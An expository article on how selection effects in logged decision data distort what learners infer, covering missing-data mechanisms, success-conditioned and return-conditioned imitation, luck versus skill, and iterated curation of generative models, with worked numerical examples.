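# Selection effects in logged decision data and the values learned from them

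## How do episodes drop out of a record of decisions?

Hospitals, lenders, film sites and robotics laboratories keep records of decisions that describe the situation, the choice made and the outcome. People use these records to learn which choices work well and, increasingly, to train machines. The records are almost never complete. Some cases are never written down, and others are missing their outcomes. The cases that remain tend to differ from those that drop out, and this difference is called a selection effect. A system that learns from the remaining cases may misjudge which actions work and, where the record consists of people's reactions, what people want.

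The terms for decisions come from reinforcement learning, and those for gaps in the record come from the statistics of missing data. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act to collect reward.

### Episodes, returns and value functions

When a courier drives parcels across a city, one delivery run, from the depot to the last doorstep, is an episode. It has states (where the van is, how heavy the traffic is), actions (turn, wait, carry on) and an outcome. An episode is also called a trajectory, a word that Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, use for the sequence of states and actions itself.

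The behaviour policy is the rule the courier uses to pick turns. It need not be good or even explicit, and could be "ring road on weekdays, short cut when late" or a computer program. The behaviour policy produced the data, but the rule that someone now hopes to learn from the data may be quite different.

The return is the total reward over an episode. If the courier earns £2 for each punctual parcel and forfeits £5 for each lost one, an episode with nine punctual parcels and one lost parcel has a return of £13. Rewards in long episodes are commonly discounted, which means multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, with γ between 0 and 1.

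A value function gives the expected return from some point onwards, which depends on the policy followed from there. V^π(s) is the expected return from state s when following policy π, and Q^π(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following π. For example, being at the bridge at half past eight is worth more money to a calm courier than to one who panics in traffic.

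Value in this sense is a forecast of a number, whereas human values are what people care about. The courier may care about getting home for dinner or not frightening cyclists, and a reward measured in pounds includes neither. When the reward comes from people, as star ratings do, a gap in the record can distort both the forecast and our understanding of what those people care about. These are still separate errors, since a film site could predict average ratings perfectly and be wrong about what its viewers want from an evening.

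Outcome-conditioned learning trains a policy to predict which action the driver took, given the state and the outcome ω that followed, by maximising the sum of log π(a | s, ω) over the recorded steps. Unlike many reinforcement learning methods, it does not estimate a value function to choose actions. To use the policy, one supplies a good outcome and takes the action it predicts. A trainee who looks through the logbook for runs that finished before noon and copies their turns is doing this by hand. In *RvS*, Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues (2021) treat each recorded action as a demonstration of how to reach whatever outcome followed. *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (2022) calls the method outcome-conditioned behavioural cloning.

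The crudest method related to outcome conditioning keeps only the best episodes and imitates them. Gammelli and colleagues describe a version that ranks demonstrations by return and keeps the top k per cent. For a set of maze tasks, Emmons and colleagues ran a baseline that copied only the runs that reached the goal. They also found that a plain two-layer network with outcome conditioning was competitive with far more elaborate methods in every suite of tasks they tried, though it was comparatively weak on data from random behaviour.

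### Where the losses happen

The earliest loss happens before there is anything to record. If no courier ever takes the tunnel, the logbook has no tunnel runs, however carefully it is kept. This is a failure of overlap, also called positivity, which is the condition that every relevant kind of case has a non-zero chance of appearing. In *Towards a Holistic Understanding of Selection Bias for Causal Effect Identification*, Qiu, Kovačević and colleagues (2026) distinguish poor overlap, which is a property of the process that generated the data, from selection, which distorts how data enter the analysis. The line is a little blurry in practice because, as they also note, selection can destroy overlap that was there to begin with.

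Other episodes happen but are never recorded. Suppose a researcher uses insurance claims to study whether gum treatment affects the risk of diabetes. *Addressing Selection and Confounding Biases in Dental Claims Data* points out that the treatment shows up only for people with dental cover and the diagnosis only for people with medical cover. People who don't have both are missing from the data entirely, without even a blank entry, even if nobody meant to exclude them.

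More often, only the start of an episode is recorded. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data*, give the example of intensive-care records for sepsis. Patients who die have shorter records, and they typically had higher scores on a scale of organ failure. The patients still in the data are therefore healthier on average than the original group was, and an analyst who ignores this can misjudge how a treatment affects the score. Wang and colleagues concentrate on monotone missingness, where everything after a patient leaves is missing, including the rest of the return.

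Curators remove episodes deliberately, often for good reasons. The protocol in *Facet-0* (2026), a project on robots that handle objects by touch, rejects any demonstration whose sensor channels drift too far out of step, which has no obvious connection with whether the robot succeeded. The protocol also cuts stretches where a sensor saturates, and those cuts might be related to success, since a force sensor presumably saturates when the arm hits something hard. *Visible Touch* (2026), another robotics project, kept 397 of 400 demonstrations and dropped three in which the operator had paused the robot and never moved it. It reports that the loss had no measurable effect on how training converged. This is a weak check, because convergence on the kept data cannot show what the discarded data would have taught, but that matters little when only three idle episodes were dropped.

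Selection matters much more when an episode's outcome determines whether it is kept. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot datasets, reports that most of these datasets lean heavily towards successful expert demonstrations, and that their makers frequently discard failures and near-failures or label them only coarsely.

Finally, people may choose not to share what happened to them. Qiu and colleagues imagine a government that opens free fitness centres and measures the benefit to heart health with a long, digital-only, voluntary survey. The people who answer are mostly better off and better educated. They probably exercised already, so the centres do little for them, and the survey makes the scheme look much less useful than it is for the country as a whole.

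### Two options and two logs

In an invented example, people face the same choice 2,000 times, and nothing about the occasion influences which option they pick. They choose each option 1,000 times, succeeding 600 times with the safe option and 400 times with the risky one. The safe option is better, with a success rate of 60% against 40%.

Two logs record these episodes. Log A contains every safe episode and every risky success, but only 20% of the risky failures, perhaps because people would rather not write up a gamble that went wrong. Log B contains every failure and every risky success, but only 25% of the safe successes, perhaps because people don't think an uneventful success is worth reporting.

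| Kind of episode | What happened | Log A | Log B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, success | 600 | 600 | 150 |
| Safe, failure | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Risky, success | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Risky, failure | 600 | 120 | 600 |

Computing success rates from log A gives 60% for the safe option, which is right, and 77% (400 out of 520) for the risky one. This reverses the correct ranking, even though every entry in the log is true.

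An episode's selection probability is the chance that an episode with its features and outcome reaches the log. The share of any kind of episode in the log equals its true share multiplied by its selection probability and divided by the average selection probability. For risky successes, that is 0.40 × 1 / 0.52, or 0.77. If every episode had the same selection probability, the two probabilities would cancel and the log would be a smaller but fair sample. Someone who knew that only 20% of risky failures were recorded could count each recorded one five times to recover the true success rate, which is the idea behind propensity weighting. Comparing the options' recorded success rates does not show what a learner would pick up by imitating only the successes in either log.

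### Three kinds of missingness

Statisticians classify gaps in data by what the chance of a gap depends on. *Missing data in ecology* (Dumelle, Trangucci and colleagues, 2025) explains the scheme with a survey of American wetlands, in which crews give each site a vegetation score from 0 to 100 and note whether woody or herbaceous plants dominate. Y denotes the full table of values, and R denotes the pattern of gaps.

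Scores are missing completely at random if the probability of R does not depend on Y at all. The remaining scores are then a fair sample of all scores. The standard example, which *Recoverability of causal effects under presence of missing data* also uses, is a technical fault that wipes entries from a medical record.

Scores are missing at random if the probability of R depends only on values that the crews did record. Suppose scores go missing more often at woody sites, but which woody sites lack them is a matter of chance. The overall average of the recorded scores is then biased, but the average within each vegetation type is not. Since the type of every site is on record, an analyst can correct the overall average by weighting the average for each type by that type's share of the sites. "Random" is a poor word for this, and Dumelle and colleagues suspect that it causes some of the misunderstanding.

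Scores are missing not at random if the probability of R depends on the missing values themselves, even given everything on record. This would happen if crews tended to lose the scores of the poorest sites. Wang and colleagues give a more extreme example from film recommendation. If viewers rate only the films they enjoy, comedy and horror both get five stars, and a recommender that relies on the ratings will treat the two genres as equally liked.

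For logged episodes, Wang and colleagues apply the test at each step. Data are missing at random if, given the history so far, whether the next step gets recorded is independent of the next reward and the next state. This holds when a patient leaves a trial because of side effects already in the file, but not when the patient leaves because of a decline that nobody has written down. They show that standard methods of off-policy evaluation (estimating how one policy would do from data that another policy gathered) remain valid under certain conditions when data are missing at random, and can be biased when they are not. Log A's data are not missing at random, because risky episodes are recorded 100% of the time after a success and 20% of the time after a failure.

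Missing data is harder to detect in log A than in the wetland table, where each missing score leaves a blank cell that a reader can count. A missing episode leaves no trace in log A, so a reader sees 1,520 complete rows and no sign that there were ever 2,000.

The data usually cannot show which kind of missingness is present. Statisticians can test whether gaps are completely at random, but Wang and colleagues state that observed data alone cannot distinguish missing at random from missing not at random, and that this judgement has to rest on knowledge of how the gaps arose. Adding more variables is not always safer. Mathur, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *A mechanistic characterization of missingness at random* that including a fully recorded extra variable can break the missing-at-random condition where it would otherwise have held. In their reanalysis of a Stockholm health cohort,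 income was such a variable, and including it pulled the estimated effects towards zero.

### Confounding and distribution shift

Confounding is one of two other problems that people confuse with selection. It occurs when a common cause influences both the action and the outcome. Suppose the couriers take the short cut only on dry days, and dry roads make any route faster. Because the weather affects both the choice of route and the speed, the short cut will look better than it is even if the logbook records every run. If the logbook includes the weather, one can compare the short cut with other routes on dry days alone.

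Selection often has the reverse structure. Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as arising from looking only at cases that share a common effect. Presence in log A is such an effect, since it depends on both the option and the outcome. The usual advice not to adjust for a common effect doesn't help when the effect is inclusion in the database, because every row has already been selected on it. Qiu and colleagues define selection bias more broadly, as any difference between the distribution of the included cases and that of the whole population. The fitness survey fits their definition even though it involves no common effect of the centres and people's health. The term is used loosely enough that *COSMOS-E*, a guide to reviewing observational studies, warns against applying it when the groups merely differed in some important respect from the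 start.

Distribution shift is a mismatch between the situations in the training data and those in which a policy is used. It can also occur with a perfect record. A trainee who studies only a veteran's runs never sees what to do after a wrong turn. Small errors then lead to unfamiliar states where the next errors are larger, as Gammelli and colleagues describe for robots. Selection can make this worse, because a curator who deletes failed runs also deletes the wrong turns and any attempts to recover from them.

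### Why more of the same data does not help

With 520 risky episodes in log A, the standard error of the 77% estimate is about 1.8 percentage points. If people keep behaving the same way until there are 52,000, it falls to about 0.18 points. The extra episodes make the analyst more confident in the estimate, but it is still 77% when the true figure is 40%.

Mathur and colleagues point out that all estimators that assume data are missing at random, and assume nothing further that conflicts with this, converge on the same limit as the data grow, whether or not the assumption is true. If it is false, imputing the missing values and reweighting the complete cases converge on the same wrong answer, and a more sophisticated method of the same type does no better.

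Different worlds can produce the same log. Imagine a second world in which people tried the risky option only 520 times, succeeded 400 times and recorded everything. Its log would match log A row for row. The true success rate is 40% in the first world and 77% in the second, but no procedure that uses only the rows can tell the two worlds apart, however many rows there are. Qiu and colleagues give an exact condition for the effects of treatments. An average effect is recoverable from selected data only if any two admissible worlds with different average effects also differ in the data that remain after selection. Assumptions can make an effect recoverable by ruling out some worlds, and much of their paper is about which assumptions suffice.

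Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, make a related argument against the idea that more data, memory and computation would eventually solve every decision problem. Log A lacks a different kind of information, such as the 20% reporting rate or a batch of risky attempts that someone followed to the end whatever the result. Fifty such attempts would typically put the success rate at 40%, give or take 14 points, which is imprecise but far from log A's 77%.

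## What does a learner optimise when it imitates only the episodes that were kept?

A learner that imitates only successful episodes copies the proportions in which actions appear in them, without calculating a success rate. The errors that selective recording introduces into success rates therefore need not affect imitation, though imitation has other errors.

### Old probabilities times success rates

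Write π₀(a | s) for the probability that the behaviour policy takes action a in state s. Suppose that every episode ends in success or failure and that success is the only reward. The behaviour policy's value functions, Q(s, a) and V(s), are then simply probabilities of eventual success. Success conditioning learns a new policy, π₊, which gives each action the share it has among the episodes that passed through s and went on to succeed. Bayes' rule turns this share into a formula:

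π₊(a | s) = π₀(a | s) × Q(s, a) / V(s)

The new probability of an action is its old probability multiplied by its success rate, then divided by V(s) so that the probabilities add up to one.

In the complete record, people chose the safe option, which succeeds 60% of the time, as often as the risky one, which succeeds 40% of the time. Half of all episodes therefore succeeded, and a policy that imitates only those picks the safe option with probability 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.5, or 60%. It succeeds 52% of the time, compared with 50% for the people it learned from. This improvement is small, since always choosing the safe option would succeed 60% of the time.

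The steps are small because no action's probability can grow by a factor of more than 1/V(s), since Q in the formula cannot exceed 1. Where half of all episodes succeed, the probability of an action that never fails can only double. If people took it once in a thousand times, the learner takes it twice in a thousand. An action that nobody took still has a probability of zero.

A learner that trains on failures as well as successes has to push the probabilities of the failures down. The logarithm of a probability can fall without limit, which can wreck the model. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) points out that discarding the failures keeps training stable because the remaining objective has an upper bound.

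### How far one step goes

*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) gives an example in which imitating only the successful episodes achieves almost nothing. One option succeeds with probability 0.495 and the other with probability 0.505, and the behaviour policy picks them equally often. Imitating the successes raises the share of the better option from 50% to 50.5%, and the success rate from 0.5 to 0.50005. Always choosing the better option would give 0.505, so imitation closes 1% of the gap. More data would not help, because this is the result with unlimited data.

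Russo attributes the size of the step to action-influence, which for a given state is the standard deviation of Q across the actions the behaviour policy takes there, divided by the mean and then squared. It is (0.005 / 0.5)² = 0.0001 in Russo's example and (0.1 / 0.5)² = 0.04 for the safe and risky options.

At every state, action-influence equals the relative gain in success from choosing the next action by the new policy and then following the old one. It also equals the χ² (chi-squared) divergence between the two policies, which is the sum over actions of (π₊ − π₀)² / π₀. For the safe and risky options, success rises from 50% to 52%, a relative gain of 4%, and the divergence is 0.1² / 0.5 for each option, or 0.04 in total. Both equalities follow from rearranging the formula above into π₊/π₀ − 1 = (Q − V)/V, which means that the relative change in an action's probability equals its relative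 advantage over the average action.

In a longer episode the later choices improve as well, so the total gain from any state is at least as large as its action-influence. Action-influence is a squared quantity and so never negative, which means exact success conditioning cannot lower the success rate. When it fails, it barely changes the policy, either because the behaviour policy always does the same thing or because its choices make little difference to the outcome.

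Russo's main theorem identifies the optimisation problem that π₊ solves. It is a trust-region problem, meaning one that maximises an estimate of improvement while limiting how far the new policy may stray from the old. Such limits are common in reinforcement learning because the estimate relies on the states that the old policy visited, and it becomes unreliable once the new policy goes elsewhere. In this case the problem is to choose π so as to

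maximise Σ d(s) × Σ π(a | s) × [Q(s, a) − V(s)]

subject to Σ d₊(s) × χ²(π, π₀) ≤ Σ d₊(s) × I(s)

Here d(s) is the expected number of visits to state s in an episode, d₊(s) is the same expectation among successful episodes, and I(s) is the action-influence. The inner sum in the first line runs over actions, and all other sums run over states. The variation in the data sets the trust-region limit, which an engineer chooses in most trust-region methods. The proof uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to derive an upper bound on the objective, which π₊ attains.

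The χ² divergence makes this method conservative. It divides by π₀, so adding probability to a rare action raises the divergence a lot, while dropping a common one raises it fairly little. Suppose the behaviour policy takes some action once in 10,000 times and the divergence is limited to 1. Under χ², the new policy can take that action about 1% of the time. Under the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a more common measure of distance between policies, it could do so about 16% of the time.

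These results describe a perfectly trained learner. For an imperfect one, Russo shows that the success rate differs from that of π₊ by at most √(MΔ/2), where Δ is the excess prediction loss over an episode and M measures the mismatch between the states in the successful episodes and the states the new policy reaches. M is 1 when actions fully determine what happens next, as when a model adds words to a text. An excess loss of 0.02 then changes the success rate by at most 10 percentage points, which is a loose bound compared with the 2-point gain in the example above.

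### Repeating the step

A single update may barely change the policy, so practitioners often repeat it, gathering new episodes with the updated policy each time. Russo left open where this leads. In *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, Brun and Sun (2026) proved that, under mild conditions, the success rate converges to that of the best policy that uses only actions the first policy took. If the first policy never took the tunnel, later policies won't take it either. They credit Štrupl and colleagues with an earlier proof of convergence, under somewhat different assumptions, for a method that makes the same update.

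For a one-off choice, the probability of each action after k rounds is proportional to π₀(a) × R(a)^k, where R(a) is the action's success rate. The odds in favour of the safe option therefore grow by a factor of 1.5 per round, and after ten rounds the learner chooses it 98% of the time. In Russo's example the factor is only 1.02, so the learner needs about 230 rounds to choose the better option 99% of the time. Brun and Sun's general bound guarantees this within 461 rounds.

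For longer tasks with discounted rewards, Brun and Sun show that getting within ε of the best achievable value takes at most on the order of 1/ε^p rounds, where p depends on the task and can be very large. Standard methods that estimate value functions need only on the order of log(1/ε) rounds. These are worst-case bounds, so typical tasks may go faster. Brun and Sun also regard the slowness as partly a virtue, because the policy never changes abruptly and keeps some probability on every action it started with.

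That last property holds for exact calculation, but not necessarily for real samples. If the policy takes an action one time in a thousand, a batch of 500 successes will probably contain no example of it, and a learner that copies the proportions in the batch will then never take it again. Brun and Sun leave open how many episodes each round would need.

### When "kept" takes the place of "successful"

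The algebra uses success only as a yes-or-no label on an episode, so any other yes-or-no label would work. To handle graded rewards, Russo labels an episode with return Y between 0 and 1 a success with probability Y, drawing the label once and then treating it as fixed. All the theorems still apply, and maximising the chance of a success label is the same as maximising the expected return.

Now put the selection probability in place of Y, so that the label means "this episode reached the training data". Let K(s, a) be the probability that an episode reaches the training data after the behaviour policy takes a in s, and let K(s) be its average over actions. A learner that imitates everything in the training data then learns

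π_kept(a | s) = π₀(a | s) × K(s, a) / K(s)

This follows from Russo's result, so the consequences of that result apply here too. The new policy's episodes are at least as likely to be kept as the old policy's. The new policy maximises the estimated improvement in that likelihood, within a χ² limit determined by the data. The selection rule thus acts as the learner's reward, even if nobody thought of it as one. If a laboratory's software drops recordings longer than two minutes, a robot that imitates the rest will favour actions that finish within two minutes, whether or not speed helps with the task.

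The derivation assumes that an episode's chance of being kept depends only on the episode itself. This assumption fails when the chance also depends on the other episodes, as when a curator keeps the best of each batch. The same pattern still appears in such cases, but in a modified form.

Imitating only the kept episodes is closely related to ordinary reinforcement learning. Russo shows that if the learner takes one small training step on the successful episodes before gathering new ones, the step points in the same direction as a step of REINFORCE, a classic method that adjusts a policy directly to increase expected reward. If the learner trains on kept episodes instead, the same step makes its future episodes more likely to be kept. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, show that imitating curated data maximises a lower bound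 on the reinforcement learning objective when rewards are sparse. They also propose a weighted version that tightens the bound and can improve performance. This helps if the curators select for what they want, but otherwise a tighter bound presumably makes the learner pursue the wrong objective more efficiently.

### Logs A and B again

Log A is missing 480 risky failures and nothing else. Its successes are 600 safe and 400 risky episodes, exactly as in the complete record, so a learner that imitates them chooses the safe option 60% of the time. The missing failures do not affect this learner because it would have discarded them anyway, but they reverse the ranking of the two options for an analyst who compares success rates.

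Log B is missing 75% of the safe successes, so it contains 150 safe successes and 400 risky ones. All of these successes are real, but a learner that imitates them chooses the risky option 73% of the time and succeeds only 45% of the time, less often than the people it learned from.

For a learner that imitates only recorded successes, K is an option's success rate multiplied by the share of its successes that reach the log. In log B this is 0.6 × 0.25, or 0.15, for the safe option and 0.4 × 1, or 0.4, for the risky one, so the learner favours the risky option even though the safe one succeeds more often. How often failures are recorded does not affect K, but recording one option's successes more often than the other's distorts the comparison. The learner would favour the safe option if more than two thirds of that option's successes reached the log, instead of 25%.

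Comparing success rates depends on a different condition, that successes and failures of the same option are equally likely to reach the log. Suppose log B had also lost 75% of the safe option's failures. That option would then have 150 successes and 100 failures, which gives the correct success rate of 60%. A learner that imitated the successes would still choose the risky option 73% of the time. Which method is more reliable depends on which episodes are missing.

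| Episodes imitated | Share of safe choices | True success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original choices) | 50% | 50% |
| Successes in the complete record | 60% | 52% |
| Successes in log A | 60% | 52% |
| Everything in log A | 66% | 53% |
| Successes in log B | 27% | 45% |
| Everything in log B | 35% | 47% |

Oddly, a learner that imitates everything in log A, failures included, does slightly better than one that imitates all the true successes.

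### When a stand-in for success helps

Russo's Proposition 7.1 explains this oddity. It concerns a proxy, meaning any label that someone uses in place of true success, and it compares the immediate gain in true success from imitating episodes with the proxy label to the gain from imitating true successes:

gain with proxy / gain with true success = √(Ĩ / I) × correlation

I is the usual action-influence, and Ĩ is the same quantity calculated from the proxy. The first factor therefore measures how sharply the proxy separates the actions, relative to how sharply true success separates them. The correlation compares the actions' advantages under the proxy with their true advantages, weighting each action by how often the behaviour policy takes it. It shows whether the proxy separates the actions in the right direction.

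Presence in log A is a proxy of this kind. The log contains all safe episodes and 52% of risky ones, a sharper contrast than 60% against 40%, and the contrast favours the better option. The first factor is 1.58 and the correlation is 1, so the gain is 3.2 percentage points instead of 2. The gain is larger by luck, because people left out risky failures, and leaving out failures counts against whichever option fails more. If they had also left out safe failures at the same rate, much of the advantage would have disappeared.

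For the successes in log B, the first factor is even larger, at 2.27, but the correlation is −1, so a gain of 2 points becomes a loss of 4.5. A sharper proxy does more harm when the correlation is negative. With only two options, the correlation must be 1 or −1. With more options it can lie anywhere in between, and a somewhat misaligned proxy may still be worth using if it is sharp enough. Russo applies the result to return thresholds, which help up to a point and then begin to reward volatile options.

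This also limits a diagnostic that Russo proposes. The χ² distance between the old and new policies equals the immediate relative gain, so an engineer can estimate the gain by comparing the two policies, without trying out the new one. In log B the distance is 0.21, and the chance of producing a recorded success does rise by 21%, from 27.5% to 33.2%. But the chance of producing a real success falls by 9%, which the diagnostic does not detect.

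### Many rounds of curation

Small biases in a selection rule can become large if each generation of a model learns from the selected output of the last. If people record new episodes as they did in log B, the odds that the learner chooses the risky option grow by a factor of 2.67 each round. It chooses that option 73% of the time after one round, 88% after two and 95% after three, and its true success rate falls towards 40%.

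Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) studied this process for image generators in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. Users often see several images and pick one, and the chosen images can end up in the training data for later models. In their mathematical model, a person chooses among K images with probabilities proportional to e^r, where r is the image's reward to that person. As K grows, an image's probability in the next generation approaches its old probability multiplied by e^r and divided by the average of e^r. This is the success-conditioning formula with e^r in place of the success rate. They proved that the average of e^r rises in every round by at least an amount proportional to the variance of e^r, and eventually reaches its maximum. By then the model produces only images with the highest reward, so variety can remain only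 among images that tie for it.

They tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. In each round they generated 50,000 images, kept 2,500 and retrained the model. When they kept images that a classifier labelled as aeroplanes, the output collapsed to aeroplanes within ten rounds. In a second experiment, which is more relevant to accidental selection, they kept images that the classifier was confident about, whatever the class. The proportions of the classes still became increasingly unequal. The classifier's confidence differed between classes, so selecting for confidence favoured some classes over others, even though the rule did not refer to class.

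In *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025) allowed for noisy curators with different tastes. They proved that if each generation trains only on curated output, an arbitrarily small change in the reward can lead to a final model that has nothing in common with the original one. This requires some near-ties for the highest reward, which are probably common. For example, suppose two options succeed equally often, but the log keeps all the successes of one and 99% of the successes of the other. The preference for the first option grows slowly and never fades by itself, so that option takes 99% of the choices after about 460 rounds.

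Mixing in data that the curators did not filter counteracts the drift. When Ferbach and colleagues gave real photographs two thirds of the weight in training, the classes stayed roughly balanced while the reward still rose. Zhao and colleagues guarantee stability if the share of such reference data exceeds (K − 1)/K, which is half for a choice between two images and 90% for a choice among ten. Smaller shares may also work, but *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reports that adding a limited amount of real data failed to protect a model from curators who were deliberately trying to mislead it.

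### Several goals in one log

The discussion so far has assumed a single definition of success, but outcome-conditioned learning often uses one log to learn many goals. A failed attempt at one goal can then serve as an example of reaching another. *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* shows that reusing attempts this way can make a policy worse, even with unlimited data and a perfect learner.

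In a hypothetical set of 1,000 courier runs, half the customers ask for an early delivery and half for a gentle one. Every run turns out either early or gentle. The short cut gives an early delivery 60% of the time and the ring road 40%. The couriers know this, so 90% of those asked for an early delivery take the short cut, and 90% of those asked for a gentle one take the ring road. Couriers asked for an early delivery therefore make one 58% of the time.

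A learner pools all the runs and imitates the early ones. Across both groups, 500 runs took the short cut and 500 took the ring road; 300 of the short-cut runs and 200 of the ring-road runs were early. When asked for speed, the learner therefore takes the short cut only 60% of the time and delivers early 52% of the time. The labels record what each run achieved but not what the courier was trying to do, so the learner doesn't pick up the couriers' skill at matching the route to the request.

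*Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* describes the process as two steps, in which the learner first averages the policies for the different goals and then multiplies by success rates, as in the formula above. The second step always helps, but the first can lower returns by more than the second raises them. In the paper's example, with two tasks and a continuous range of actions, returns fall by about 13%. In some cases, repeating the procedure makes the policy worse every time.

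Averaging across goals does harm where different goals pass through the same states and need different actions there. If the goals call for similar actions, pooling gives the learner more examples of the right action. If they lead through entirely different states, pooling has no effect. If everyone pursues the same single goal throughout, there is no averaging step, which is why the paper's result is compatible with Russo's guarantee.

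The proposed repair is to train a second model that predicts actions without seeing the goal. Dividing the first model's probabilities by the second's isolates the effect of the success rates, and the learner multiplies this ratio by the original policy for the given goal. In the courier example, the ratio is 0.6/0.5 for the short cut and 0.4/0.5 for the ring road. Multiplying the original 90% and 10% by these ratios raises the short cut's share to 93%. The repair needs the original policy for each goal, so a log that omits the customers' requests would not be enough.

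On an existing set of simulated control tasks, the repair produced a median improvement of only 3%. According to the paper, this is because the data for these tasks is nearly uniform, which makes averaging fairly harmless. The median improvement was 149% when the researchers skewed the mix of actions in the data, and 62% when they skewed the mix of goals.

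## When does learning from high returns mistake luck for skill?

A learner can introduce its own selection effect even when the log is complete, for example by imitating the episodes with the highest returns. If returns depend partly on chance, those episodes contain more good luck than average, and imitating their actions, as Russo puts it, "cannot re-create the luck".

### Asking for a return

The best-known method of this kind is the Decision Transformer (Chen and colleagues, 2021), which is outcome-conditioned learning with the return as the outcome and a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, as the network. Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022) describe the steps in *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. For each moment in each logged episode, a program computes the return-to-go, the sum of the rewards from then until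 the end. The network takes the recent returns-to-go, states and actions as input and learns to predict the next action. To use the trained network, an engineer supplies a target return. The program subtracts each reward from the target as it arrives, so a target of £13 becomes £9 once the van has earned £4. RvS, the simpler method that Emmons and colleagues tested, uses only the current state, without the earlier history, and replaces the return-to-go with the average reward per remaining step.

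Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, derive the policy that such methods learn from unlimited data when the target return is g:

π(a | s, g) = π₀(a | s) × P(g | s, a) / P(g | s)

This is the success-conditioning formula, with the chance of a return of exactly g in place of the success rate.

### A gambling task

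In *You Can't Count on Luck*, Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) built a task with a single decision and three actions. One action always gives a reward of 1. The other two are gambles with average rewards of −2.5 and −5. Half the time, the gamble that averages −2.5 also gives a reward of 1. The behaviour policy picks each action a third of the time.

Suppose an engineer asks for a return of 1. Of the logged episodes with a return of exactly 1, two thirds used the certain action and one third were wins on the smaller gamble. The learner copies these proportions, so it gambles a third of the time. Its average return is 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5), or −0.17, although one of its actions always returns 1. More data would not help. Asking for more than 1 would be worse, since only a gamble could return that much.

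The learner imitates only the episodes in which the gamble wins, so gambling always has a return of 1 in the data it learns from. No policy could produce such a set of episodes in the real task. Conservative Q-learning, which estimates value functions and deliberately errs on the low side, solves the task perfectly because it averages the wins with the losses.

### Why the guarantee still holds

Exact success conditioning never lowers the success rate, and the gambling task is consistent with this. Success here means a return of exactly 1. The behaviour policy succeeds half the time, and the learner succeeds five times in six. The average return also rises, from −2.17 to −0.17, but the learner still falls well short of the best policy.

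A rarer target can greatly lower the average return. *Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which one action returns 10 for certain and another returns 100 with a probability of 1%. Suppose that the second action otherwise returns nothing and that the log contains both equally often, so the average return is 5.5. A learner with a target of 100 always chooses the second action, and its average return falls to 1. Its chance of getting 100 rises from 0.5% to 1%, as the guarantee requires. The guarantee applies to the probability of the event the learner conditions on, here a return of 100, and not to the expected return.

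Russo's labels for graded returns mark an episode as a success with probability equal to its return, which makes the two objectives agree. When returns are rescaled so that 100 becomes 1, the certain action is labeled a success 10% of the time and the long shot 1%. A learner that imitates these successes takes the certain action 91% of the time and averages a return of 9.2 on the original scale.

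Engineers often count any episode whose return exceeds a threshold as a success. Russo illustrates the effect with 100 arms, or options like the levers of slot machines, which the behaviour policy pulls equally often. One special arm has an average reward of 0.9, and its rewards are usually close to that. The other 99 average 0.5, with most of their rewards near 0 or 1. Since those 99 arms have the same average, the learner's expected reward depends only on how often it pulls the special one. Russo's distributions imply roughly the following results.

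| Episodes imitated | Special arm's share | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.0% | 0.504 |
| Successes, labelled with probability equal to the reward | 1.8% | 0.507 |
| Rewards above 0.8 | 3.0% | 0.512 |
| Rewards above 0.99 | 0.2% | 0.501 |

The special arm exceeds the 0.8 threshold 92% of the time, and the volatile arms about 30% of the time. That contrast is sharper than 0.9 against 0.5, so the threshold helps more than the faithful labels do. The gain disappears at a threshold of about 0.97. At 0.99 the order reverses, because the special arm returns that much only 1.5% of the time and the volatile arms about 7%. In terms of the earlier result on proxies, raising the threshold first sharpens the proxy and then makes its correlation with true advantage negative.

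### Which outcomes can a learner reproduce?

Paster and colleagues call a goal consistently achievable if the policy trained to reach it always does so. Their theorem gives an exact condition for this, covering any goal that the log contains. At every step t,

P(s_t | s₀, a₀, …, a_{t−1}) = P(s_t | s₀, a₀, …, a_{t−1}, goal reached)

Once someone knows the starting state and the actions so far, learning that the episode reached its goal must add no information about how the environment behaved. In the gambling task, a return of 1 fails this test as a goal, because reaching it means that if the agent gambled, it won. Taking the certain action is a goal that passes, because it describes only the agent's choice.

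Yang and colleagues found a counterexample to the original theorem, which covered policies that look only at the current state. In a task with no randomness, an agent chooses 0 or 1 twice and succeeds if the choices match. The log contains all four combinations equally often, so each choice is 0 in half of the matching episodes. A policy without memory that learns from the matching episodes therefore picks at random both times, and its choices match only half the time. Paster and colleagues corrected the theorem to require a policy that remembers the episode so far, though they report that policies without memory work well in practice.

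Their method, ESPER, replaces each episode's return with the average return of episodes that behaved similarly. It has three phases.

1. A neural network sorts the episodes into clusters. Training rewards it if the cluster label helps a second network predict the actions, and penalises it if the label helps a third network predict the environment's next state. With the penalty alone, the sorter could simply put every episode in one cluster.
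2. Another network learns the average return of each cluster.
3. An ordinary return-conditioned policy trains on the log, with these averages in place of the actual returns.

In the gambling task, each ideal cluster contains one action, and the clusters' average returns are −5, −2.5 and 1. A target of 1 then matches only the action that always returns 1.

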